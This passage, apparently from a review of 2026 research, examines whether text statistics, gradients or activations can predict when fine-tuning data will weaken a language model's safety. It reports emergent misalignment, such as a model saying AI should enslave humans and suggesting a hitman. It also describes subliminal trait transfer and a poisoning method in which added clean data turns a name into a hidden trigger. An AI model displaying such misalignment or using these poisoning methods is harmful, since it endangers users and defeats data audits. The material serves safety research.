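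An appendix repeats the experiment on two other models, using only the PEZ attack. Qwen 2.5 7B started at an ASR of 23.0%, which rose to between 23.3% and 24.0% after training on the ordinary datasets and to 41.3% and 54.0% after training on the harmful ones. Falcon 7B started at 21.3% and ended at 21.3% to 22.5% with the ordinary datasets and at 38.8% and 52.5% with the harmful ones. Harmful data had a large effect on both models, but the order of the ordinary datasets differed between models, with Alpaca the worst of the four on Qwen and cybersecurity the worst on Falcon. The appendix gives no correlations with text statistics for these models.

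### Similarity to the safety data

Fine-tuning on harmless data with short answers can make a model much less safe. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters using the representations of Llama 2 7B Chat, then fine-tuned that model on 100 examples from a cluster of list questions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy. The share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, according to an automated judge, rose from 0% to 56%. A similar cluster from Dolly raised it to 69%, and 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 75%. Checking the data for toxicity or response length would not have identified these lists as dangerous.

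Hsiung and colleagues suggest that training on such similar examples causes the damage by making the model fit too narrowly. But the examples they print from both clusters are mostly lists or item-by-item classifications, so the format could be responsible instead.

Their main experiment tests a different kind of similarity, between the fine-tuning data and the data that originally taught the model to refuse. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own models, starting from pretrained ones. They used 52,000 conversations to teach the models to follow instructions, and added refusals of harmful requests drawn from a pool of about 7,700.

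To measure similarity, they ran every example through a chat model without safety training and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of the response. A refusal's score was its average cosine similarity to all the examples in the fine-tuning set. For each fine-tuning set, they trained one model on the most similar refusals, one on the least similar and one on a random selection, with either 1,000 or 5,000 refusals. They then fine-tuned these models on one of four sets: the 100 list examples, 100 harmful examples, Alpaca, or SAMSum, which contains chat summaries.

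Without any added defense, models trained on the most similar refusals were more harmful than those trained on the least similar in 35 of 36 comparisons. The median difference was 5 points. The abstract gives a maximum of 10.33, but the difference reached 20 points for Gemma 2 2B on chat summaries. The exception was Llama 2 7B with 5,000 refusals and the harmful examples, where the model trained on the least similar refusals was 2.7 points more harmful.

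The effect is consistently in the same direction, but its size is hard to interpret. The next table shows how much higher the harmfulness score was with the most similar refusals than with the least similar ones, before and after fine-tuning. Each figure is an average over the four fine-tuning sets.

| Starting model | Refusals | Difference before fine-tuning | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
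| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5,000 | −0.8 | 3.9 |

On Llama 2 13B and both Gemma models, the models trained on similar refusals were already less safe before fine-tuning. Some of the later difference may therefore reflect worse safety training rather than less durable safety. Hsiung and colleagues note that the least similar refusals had a wider spread of similarity scores, and more varied refusals might teach a model to refuse more kinds of request. On Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 0.6B, the versions trained on different refusals started out nearly equally safe, so these comparisons are the best tests of durability. The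 average effect on these two models was only 2 to 4 points.

If similarity were the main cause, random refusals should also give a result between the two extremes. With Alpaca, they gave the worst result in six of nine comparisons. But individual comparisons are noisy, because the scores appear to be based on about 300 requests.

Two other choices affected safety more than similarity did. On Llama 2 7B, training on all 7,700 refusals gave a safer model than training on the 5,000 least similar ones, whichever dataset was used for fine-tuning afterward. Mixing safety examples into Alpaca, at 3% of the data, cut the harmfulness score from 45% to 28% for the model trained on the most similar refusals. Using the least similar refusals instead, without the safety examples, cut it only to 40%.

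This evidence is indirect for a developer choosing between fine-tuning sets, because Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety data and compared the results for one fine-tuning set at a time. They propose that companies use the measure to choose a starting model for a customer's dataset. Calculating it requires access to each model's safety data, which people who download open models usually don't have.

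### The same code with a different request

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every response was code with a security flaw, without any comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of the ordinary questions in a set unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to someone fed up with their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

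Two control datasets help identify the cause. One contained secure code for similar tasks. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Neither produced comparable misalignment. Betley and colleagues conclude that the misalignment depends on the intent the responses seem to show. Insecure code looks like an attempt to harm the user when the flaw is hidden, but like help when the user asked for it.

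The educational control is a severe test for text statistics because its responses are identical to those in the harmful dataset. Any statistic computed from the responses alone, such as average length, toxicity or lexical diversity, must be the same for both. Only the prompts differ, and a statistic that detected the difference would still have to be linked to safety. A toxicity score would also do little to distinguish the insecure code from the secure code, since neither contains abuse. The text does contain evidence of the danger, however, because a security expert or a capable language model reading the harmful examples could find the flaws and see that nobody had asked for them. Gradients computed on the response also depend on the prompt, so they could in principle distinguish the harmful dataset from the educational control.

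ASR can also fail to detect broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but mostly still refused openly harmful requests. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Even a perfect forecast of ASR could therefore make the insecure-code dataset look fairly safe.

The wording of a test also affects whether it detects the behavior. Misaligned answers became more common when models were asked to reply in the form of Python code, even in models that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, a model trained on insecure code was misaligned only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The rate of misaligned answers varies with the starting model too, from almost zero in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1.

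Datasets other than insecure code also have this effect. Betley and colleagues cite work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports caused misalignment in up to 40% of answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. Many of the numbers had sinister associations, such as 666, so someone reading the data might still have become suspicious.

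### Traits that readers cannot find in the text

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) removed even that clue in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They found that a model can acquire a trait from data that never mentions it, which they call subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that wasn't a plain list and kept 10,000 of the rest. After fine-tuning on these lists, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a copy without the instruction had no such effect.

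Misalignment spread in the same way. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code wrote number lists, and the researchers removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with negative associations. The model trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, while control models trained on lists from the secure-code and educational versions stayed below 1%. The researchers also tried worked solutions to school math problems, keeping only those with correct answers that an AI judge considered harmless. A model trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

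Cloud and colleagues looked for the traits in the filtered data by reading the most common outputs, asking a language model to classify them, and putting the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably found the traits.

The effect normally requires the teacher model, which writes the data, and the student model, which trains on it, to start from the same model. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass a preference to Qwen2.5-7B. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other and reportedly share their initial weights.

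Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version for squared error is short. Let both models start with weights θ₀. The teacher acquires a trait by taking a small step Δ that lowers some loss *L*, such as the loss on answers that praise owls. On an unrelated input, its outputs then shift by about *J*Δ, where *J* contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small step toward those shifted outputs, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of the student's movement and the teacher's is

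Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

which can't be negative. Since Δ points in the direction that lowers *L*, the student's step lowers *L* too, or at worst leaves it unchanged. This holds whatever the input text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different, and imitating the teacher need not move it in the direction of Δ. The theorem covers a single small step and does not show how strong the trait will become after thousands of them. In practice, some animal preferences failed to transfer even between identical models, for reasons nobody knows.

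Fine-tuning on the same lists of numbers changes GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5-7B, so a statistic computed from the text alone cannot predict both results correctly. A developer would learn more from knowing which model wrote the data than from any average over the numbers, and Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where training data comes from.

Filtering by topic doesn't solve the problem in ordinary prose either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the training data consisted of faithful paraphrases written by a model with a favorite animal. Training on them raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when it contradicted it. In the second case, a sentiment score would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026)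 tested a public blocklist of 403 profane and otherwise objectionable terms. Even when the training loss excluded the blocklisted tokens, the student became at least a thousand times more likely to produce five toxic tokens on the list, and its perplexity did not change.

Most of these demonstrations involve harmless preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can also pass on new abilities, a hidden backdoor and a tendency to hack, but that success depends on the exact setup. A small part of the data can be responsible. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) reproduced one model's full preference for dogs by training on a tenth of the tokens, though their filters worked inconsistently across the three models they tested.

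### When clean data makes the outcome worse

If a dataset contains harmful examples, adding clean ones brings its average closer to that of a clean dataset. Predicting risk from the average therefore assumes that adding clean examples lowers the risk. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the actual risk rises instead.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned examples, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which Qwen3-8B had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. Adding the clean data turned the name Michael into a trigger. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time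 when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

More training doesn't explain the result. When Clarke and colleagues trained the model on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture took, it never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. Removing names from all the examples reduced the rate to zero in every setting they tried, so the name was essential.

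The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. The table shows how often each model displayed the unwanted behavior when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned data | Model | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 98.7% |
| Bird names no longer in use, which can cause a 19th-century persona | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
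| Cheating on tasks, with a prompt that asks for it | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits marked with a white patch and labeled 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating experiment bears most directly on safety. It uses inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the bad behavior, so that the model won't show it without the instruction. The percentages are for broadly misaligned answers, which the untrained model gave 4.3% of the time. The training set always had 970 examples, so the mixture contained only a fifth as much cheating as the poisoned set, yet it produced more than twice as much misalignment. Under a normal assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%, so a developer who tested the model without the special instruction would not have noticed the problem.

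If a detector gave each poisoned list a suspicion score of 0.8 and each clean list 0.2, the poisoned set alone would average 0.80. Adding 100,000 clean lists would lower the average to 0.23, but the rate of German answers rises from 0% to 72%. A rule that treats a higher average as more dangerous would therefore rank these two datasets in the wrong order. Reversing the rule would also fail, because the German rate does not steadily rise or fall with the average. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the rate was zero at both extremes and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned.

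Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. In those examples, the trait always occurs with both the task (continuing a list) and the name Michael. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, so it doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They formalize this with a regression model in which the share of the trait that carries over to conversations mentioning Michael is

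*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03.

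The experiments broadly agree with the formula. Replacing the clean number lists with Alpaca's general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to zero. In the cheating experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with the most closely matched clean data, 9.7% with Alpaca and 6.0% with math problems. But Gemma learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data, which the formula predicts shouldn't happen.

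The finding also undermines the practice of checking new data separately before adding it to a larger collection. Even a complete training run on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone would have revealed no problem. A useful check would have to search the final mixture for features, such as a name or template, that appear in examples from only one source. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such features, but have not tested this.

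Earlier studies usually found that clean data weakened the effect of poisoned data or made little difference. In one study of subliminal learning, replacing a quarter of the data with an unbiased model's output nearly eliminated the effect. Clarke and colleagues used small models and poisoned data they had constructed themselves, and they almost always trained the language models with LoRA. How often the same conditions arise by accident is unknown. Clarke and colleagues suggest they could plausibly arise when a developer trains a single model on the outputs of several specialized ones. If one of these was a medical model with an unwanted trait, its answers would be the poisoned data, medicine would be the trigger, and the other models' answers would be the clean data.

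## Can gradients and activations flag damaging examples before training?

Gradients and activations depend on the starting model as well as the text, so they could reveal risks that text statistics miss. In several experiments, researchers used them to rank ordinary-looking training examples by risk, and removing the riskiest ones produced a model that was harder to jailbreak. But the same approach was little better than chance at distinguishing insecure code from secure code before a model had trained on it. The scores also only rank examples and don't predict how often the fine-tuned model will comply with harmful requests.

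### How a gradient can reveal risk

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether all harmless data weakens a model's refusals or only some of it. They removed openly harmful examples from Alpaca, then used either gradients or activations to compare the rest with a few known unsafe responses. Llama 2 7B Chat had an attack success rate of 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples, 67% after fine-tuning on the 100 ranked riskiest by gradients, and 71% after fine-tuning on the 100 ranked riskiest by activations.

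A developer can use this kind of ranking defensively, by removing the highest-scoring examples and training on the rest. An example scores high if the weight change from training on it would make unsafe responses more probable. This score is a first-order influence estimate, with unsafe responses as the test data.

He and colleagues found some evidence that this can work on GSM8K's math problems. Fine-tuning on 100 random problems gave an ASR of 41%, compared with 19% for the 100 problems that gradients ranked as safest. Math accuracy was similar, at 21% and 19%. But ranking by activations gave the wrong order on this dataset. The 100 problems ranked safest gave an ASR of 47%, and the 100 ranked riskiest gave 18%.

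One difficulty is that an example can resemble unsafe responses simply because it's about the same subject. To illustrate, an invented model has two weights, the first reflecting the subject and the second reflecting whether the model complies. Training on unsafe responses would change the weights by (3, 2) on average, and training on refusals of the same requests would change them by (3, −2). Of two candidate examples, a refusal has an update of (3, −1) and a harmless how-to answer has an update of (1, 1). The table gives the dot products.

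| Example | With unsafe responses | With refusals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmful request | 7 | 11 | −4 |
| Harmless how-to answer | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A filter that scores examples only by their similarity to unsafe responses would remove the refusal first, even though the refusal helps keep the model safe. Subtracting each example's similarity to refusals corrects the order.

### Filtering almost a million examples

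*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleLoRIF, a gradient scoring method fast enough for a large instruction dataset. It calculates gradients only in the last four blocks of the network. It compresses each layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 matrix, then approximates that matrix with two lists of 32 numbers, so it stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. To compare two examples, it multiplies the dot product of their first lists by the dot product of their second lists for each layer, then adds up the results. It leaves out the inverse Hessian because it only needs to rank the examples.

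Reddy and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to score all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 against 43,469 unsafe responses, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% with the highest scores and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned four larger models on it, three times each, and attacked them with GCG. The table gives the average ASR on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

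| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by the method of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

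SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate on every model, even though none of these models was used to compute the scores. On Qwen, 32 fewer attacks out of 300 succeeded than with the full dataset. The gains were smaller, 3 to 7 points, against ActorBreaker, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns.

The 8-billion-parameter result is weaker evidence for gradients. SafeTulu lowered the attack success rate by 4.7 points, compared with 3 points for the judge's filter and 2 points for removing random examples. SafeTulu prevented only about five more successful attacks out of 300 than the judge's filter did.

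The safer models weren't simply refusing more often. On a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the refusal rate fell slightly on three models and rose by 1.6 points on Olmo. Scores for math, coding and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. Reddy and colleagues don't report the ASR of the starting models, so their results show that SafeTulu is safer training data than Tülu 3, but not how much either dataset reduces a model's safety.

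### How good a baseline is the judge?

The obvious alternative to gradients is to have a language model judge whether each example looks unsafe. Here, Qwen 3 8B rated every example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Its instructions covered profanity, violence, crime and financial advice without a disclaimer. The filter removed the 20% of examples with the worst ratings and broke ties at random.

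Random tie-breaking probably weakened this baseline considerably. The filter removed 15.4% to 15.7% of each of seven subsets containing math, code, tables or science. Reddy and colleagues take the even rates as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. The rates would also be this even if the judge rated nearly all of these examples equally safe and the filter picked among them at random. In that case, the judge flagged only about 5% of Tülu 3, and the filter removed another 15% at random.

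Results for smaller cuts fit this explanation. The table shows the GCG success rate for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Share of Tülu 3 removed | Gradient filter | Judge's filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

With 5% or 10% of the examples removed, the two filters were 1.3 points apart, which is within the noise. The gradient filter was clearly better at 20%, where the judge may have run out of examples to flag. So the gradient filter found more examples worth removing, but a developer who planned to remove only a few could have done nearly as well with the judge.

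The gradient filter also lost its benefit when it removed 40% of the data. Reddy and colleagues suggest that large cuts start to remove examples that support safety. The filter compares examples only with unsafe responses, so it has the same weakness as the first column in the invented example. Even when set to remove 20% of the data, it removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the parts of Tülu 3 that deal with harmful requests. One of the removed examples shown in the paper is a plain refusal.

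A developer can't tell from the scores alone where to stop. Reddy and colleagues found the best of their five settings by fine-tuning and attacking a model at each one, which is the work a predictor is supposed to avoid.

### Insecure code before and after training

The same paper contains a harder test, based on emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues used the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples from the original experiments and two models already fine-tuned on the insecure examples. They collected misaligned answers that these models gave to ordinary questions, then scored each code example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of those answers. In the table, an AUC above 0.5 means that insecure examples tended to score higher than secure ones.

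| Model used for gradients | Source of misaligned answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

After fine-tuning, Mistral's gradients separated secure from insecure code well, while Qwen's did so only weakly. Before fine-tuning, the AUC was close to chance for Qwen and below chance for Mistral, so a filter based on Mistral's gradients would have removed more secure code than insecure code.

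The high scores therefore attribute misalignment to training examples after the fact rather than forecast it. They require a model already trained on the insecure code, along with the misaligned answers it gave as a result, and a developer deciding whether to use the dataset would have neither. Even the "before" scores can't be computed before training, because they compare the starting model's gradients with answers that only the fine-tuned model produced.

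The AUC may also have improved after training simply because the fine-tuned models had already seen the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and training on an example changes its gradient. Scoring insecure examples held out from fine-tuning would help show how much of the AUC comes from misalignment and how much from having trained on the examples.

The signal carried over between model families in only one direction. Mistral's gradients worked almost as well with Qwen's misaligned answers as with Mistral's own. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, the AUC fell to 0.247. Secure examples scored higher than insecure ones about three times out of four, so filtering by that score would have kept mostly insecure code.

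These results seem to conflict with SafeTulu, where an untouched 0.6-billion-parameter model produced useful scores for three families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and harmful conversation is less direct, and so depends more on the particular model and its training. Model size made little difference. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models not trained on the insecure code, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

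### Ranking every example by risk

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to rank all the examples in a dataset, whereas a filter only has to find the worst ones. They fine-tuned a model on 3,000 unsafe responses and recorded how its weights changed, which gave them a danger direction. Training the starting model with DPO to prefer safe responses gave them a safety direction. An example's risk score is how far its update points in the danger direction minus how far it points in the safety direction.

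They also followed the weights during ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca. In all three models they studied, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. Safety declined less steadily. When Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its average safety rating from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4 while this movement was fastest, then dropped below 1 after the movement slowed. A model can evidently change to some extent before its safety collapses, and a score based on a single update can't show how much.

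To test the scores, Wang and colleagues divided 5,000 examples into five equal groups, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 2 7B Chat, with two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. In 10 of the 12 cases, the ASR fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest. The gradient method of He and colleagues produced this pattern in one of six cases.

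A reward model that scored only the text came close to the weight-based score when measured by the difference in ASR between the riskiest and safest groups. That difference averaged 43.8 points for the reward model and 49.9 for the weight-based score. But the reward model often put the middle groups in the wrong order, and ASR fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest in only one of six cases. Text alone was enough to find much of the dangerous data, so the label "benign" slightly overstates how safe these datasets are.

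The weight-based ranking wasn't made without knowing the outcomes either, because Wang and colleagues used them to help choose the predictor. They calculated the gradients on models partway through trial runs on Dolly or Alpaca, rather than on the untouched starting model, and chose points where safety was especially sensitive to further changes. In at least three of the 12 cases, they switched to another point because scores from the first didn't consistently predict the loss of safety. The choice matters because Qwen's attack success rate after training on the Dolly group ranked riskiest fell from 71% to 38% when the scores came from a less sensitive point.

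Their transfer tests are more encouraging. The table compares the riskiest and safest groups when the scores came from one model and a different model was trained on the data. All the runs used LoRA except the one marked as full fine-tuning.

| Model that scored the data | Model fine-tuned | Dataset | ASR, riskiest group | ASR, safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 71.3% | 2.6% |
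| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Dolly | 55.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Dolly | 28.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | Dolly | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 79.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 42.6% | 1.6% |

The five groups kept the same order in every transfer test, apart from one tie, but their ASR levels changed. Llama's safest group had an ASR of 4.7% with its own scores but 28% with Qwen's, which is too high for a developer who wants safe data. Changing the training recipe also changed the ASR, even though the scores stayed the same. The same riskiest group gave an ASR of 71% with LoRA and 11% with full fine-tuning, which used a learning rate ten times lower.

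### Measuring compliance with activations

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used activations, which take less compute than gradients, to study what changes when fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe. It found that a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had shifted toward complying with both.

DataShield looks for training examples that encourage compliance with harmful requests. It takes 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal, and calculates the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. The result is a compliance direction, taken from the layer where compliance and refusal are easiest to tell apart. For each training example, DataShield then estimates how much further the given response lies in that direction than the response the model would have written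 itself. It uses the activation at the end of the prompt in place of the model's own response, so it doesn't have to generate one. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one GPU, compared with three and a half hours for the gradient method of He and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% from samples of 10,000 Alpaca or Dolly examples. Llama 3.1 8B started with an ASR of 11% on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the full Alpaca sample raised this to 62%, compared with 33% for the filtered sample. On Dolly, filtering lowered the ASR after fine-tuning from 81% to 47%. The filter also helped Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but none of the models trained on filtered data was as safe as it had been before fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B's ASR rose from 13% to 60% even with the filtered Dolly sample.

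On all three safety tests, the results for Qwen2.5 after training on unfiltered Dolly are identical to those for Llama 3 after a different filter, so one set is probably a copying error. The filtering experiment also lacks a baseline that removes examples at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from training on fewer examples.

Comparing DataShield with Llama Guard, a text classifier, shows more clearly what activations add. Llama Guard found many of the risky examples in Dolly but was a poor guide to the safe ones. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples rated most unsafe, Llama 3 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 83% with Llama Guard's ratings and 91% with DataShield's. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 rated safest, the ASR was 67% with Llama Guard's ratings and 2% with DataShield's, compared with 37% for random examples.

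DataShield's safest examples were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a given passage, with short answers. Training on them changed the model's output very little, so they may be safe partly because they teach it little. Zhang and colleagues measured only safety, so we don't know whether a model trained on such data would learn what the developer wanted.

These findings don't support a simple rule about length. DataShield's risky examples had longer responses, but Reddy and colleagues' filter removed clearly shorter examples in six of 11 subsets and longer ones in two. Wang and colleagues grouped Dolly by response length and found no consistent relationship with attack success rate. They attributed raw gradients' bias toward short responses to the first and last tokens, which are hard to predict and make up more of a short text. Without a correction for this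 bias, the difference between their riskiest and safest groups fell from 69 points to 13.

Zhang et al. scored each dataset with the model they were going to fine-tune, so they didn't test whether the scores transfer to other models. He et al. tested this for their activation scores by training other models on the 100 Alpaca examples that scored as riskiest on Llama 2 7B. Training on these examples instead of random ones raised the ASR by 58 points on Llama 2 7B itself, 43 on Llama 2 13B, 31 on Llama 3 8B and 15 on Gemma 7B. The scores transferred to all three other models, but the effect was much weaker on Gemma, which is from a different model family.

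### Why memorization is easier to predict

Researchers have had more success predicting which training texts a model will memorize. Memorization matters for privacy because a model may repeat personal details from an email or a chat. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) gave fine-tuned models the first 50 tokens of a training text and counted the text as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded texts that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning.

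The predictor uses how well the text compresses, its perplexity, how much the loss varies between tokens, the gradient size, and how much the loss falls after one training step on the text. All of these are computed from the text and the starting model. Using one completed fine-tuning run, a classifier learns to combine them, then predicts what will happen with new data or a new model. For Pythia 1.4B, the AUC was between 0.900 and 0.999 on six datasets of web pages, books, math, code, emails and chats.

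The scores also worked as a filter. When Borkar and colleagues removed the riskiest 10% of a code dataset and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the rest, the share of memorized texts fell from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%. On the math dataset, the filter reduced memorization from 0.86% to 0.01%. Accuracy on five standard benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points.

The classifier transferred well too. With Pythia, training it on one kind of text and testing it on another gave AUCs of at least 0.907, except on WildChat, where they ranged from 0.765 to 0.849. The average AUC was 0.924 across model families, compared with 0.964 within a family. A classifier trained on the results of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted what a 14-billion-parameter one would memorize with an AUC of 0.965 for web pages, 0.909 for code and 0.734 for WildChat. Memorization rates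 again need a separate estimate, because a tenfold increase in model size multiplied them by about 2.5 to 6.8, depending on the dataset.

This success is probably mainly because the single training step measures how quickly the model learns the same 50 tokens it will later have to reproduce. A safety score, by contrast, has to predict how training on a cooking question, say, will affect the model's answer to a harmful request that appears nowhere in the data.

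Memorization also provides far more outcomes to learn from. One fine-tuning run on a million texts gives a memorization result for each text, but only one attack success rate for the whole dataset, which doesn't show which examples were responsible. To collect a thousand attack success rates, a researcher would have to fine-tune a thousand models. Checking for memorization also only requires comparing two strings of tokens, so the result doesn't depend on a judge.

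Whether a model memorizes a text also depends on the rest of the fine-tuning data. Borkar and colleagues compared texts that were about equally easy for the starting model to learn, and found that the memorized ones usually shared many more phrases with the rest of the data. For one group of math texts, the median number of matches was about 4,700 for memorized texts and 35 for the others. Repeated phrases are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable measure of how harmless examples might combine to weaken refusals.

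The predictions were least accurate on WildChat, the dataset most like instruction-tuning conversations. Checking the riskiest 1% of texts would have found 92% to 99% of the memorized web pages, depending on the model, but only 7% to 9% of the memorized chats. Borkar and colleagues trained their models to continue raw text and did not test instruction tuning.

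## Can a whole dataset's effect on behavior be forecast?

A developer deciding whether to train on a dataset needs to forecast its overall effect on behavior, whereas filtering the dataset only requires ranking its examples. Researchers published four notable attempts at such forecasts in 2026. Their methods often predicted the direction of a change correctly, and one gives fairly well-calibrated probabilities for new models and datasets. None of them reliably predicts how large a change will be.

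### Adding a dataset's average activation

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues imitate fine-tuning without changing any weights. They run every training example through the starting model, record the activations at its last token in each layer, and average them over the dataset. This gives one vector per layer, *h*. They then put test questions to the starting model and replace the activation *a* in each layer with

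*a* + *c* × *h*

The scaling factor *c* controls how strongly the dataset's average affects the answers. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behavior, such as naming the panda as a favorite animal.

Adding a vector to a model's activations is an established way to steer its answers. Researchers usually build the vector from contrasting responses, such as polite and rude ones, so that what they share cancels out. Wang and colleagues average over only the training data, so their vector also includes features that any text of the same kind would produce.

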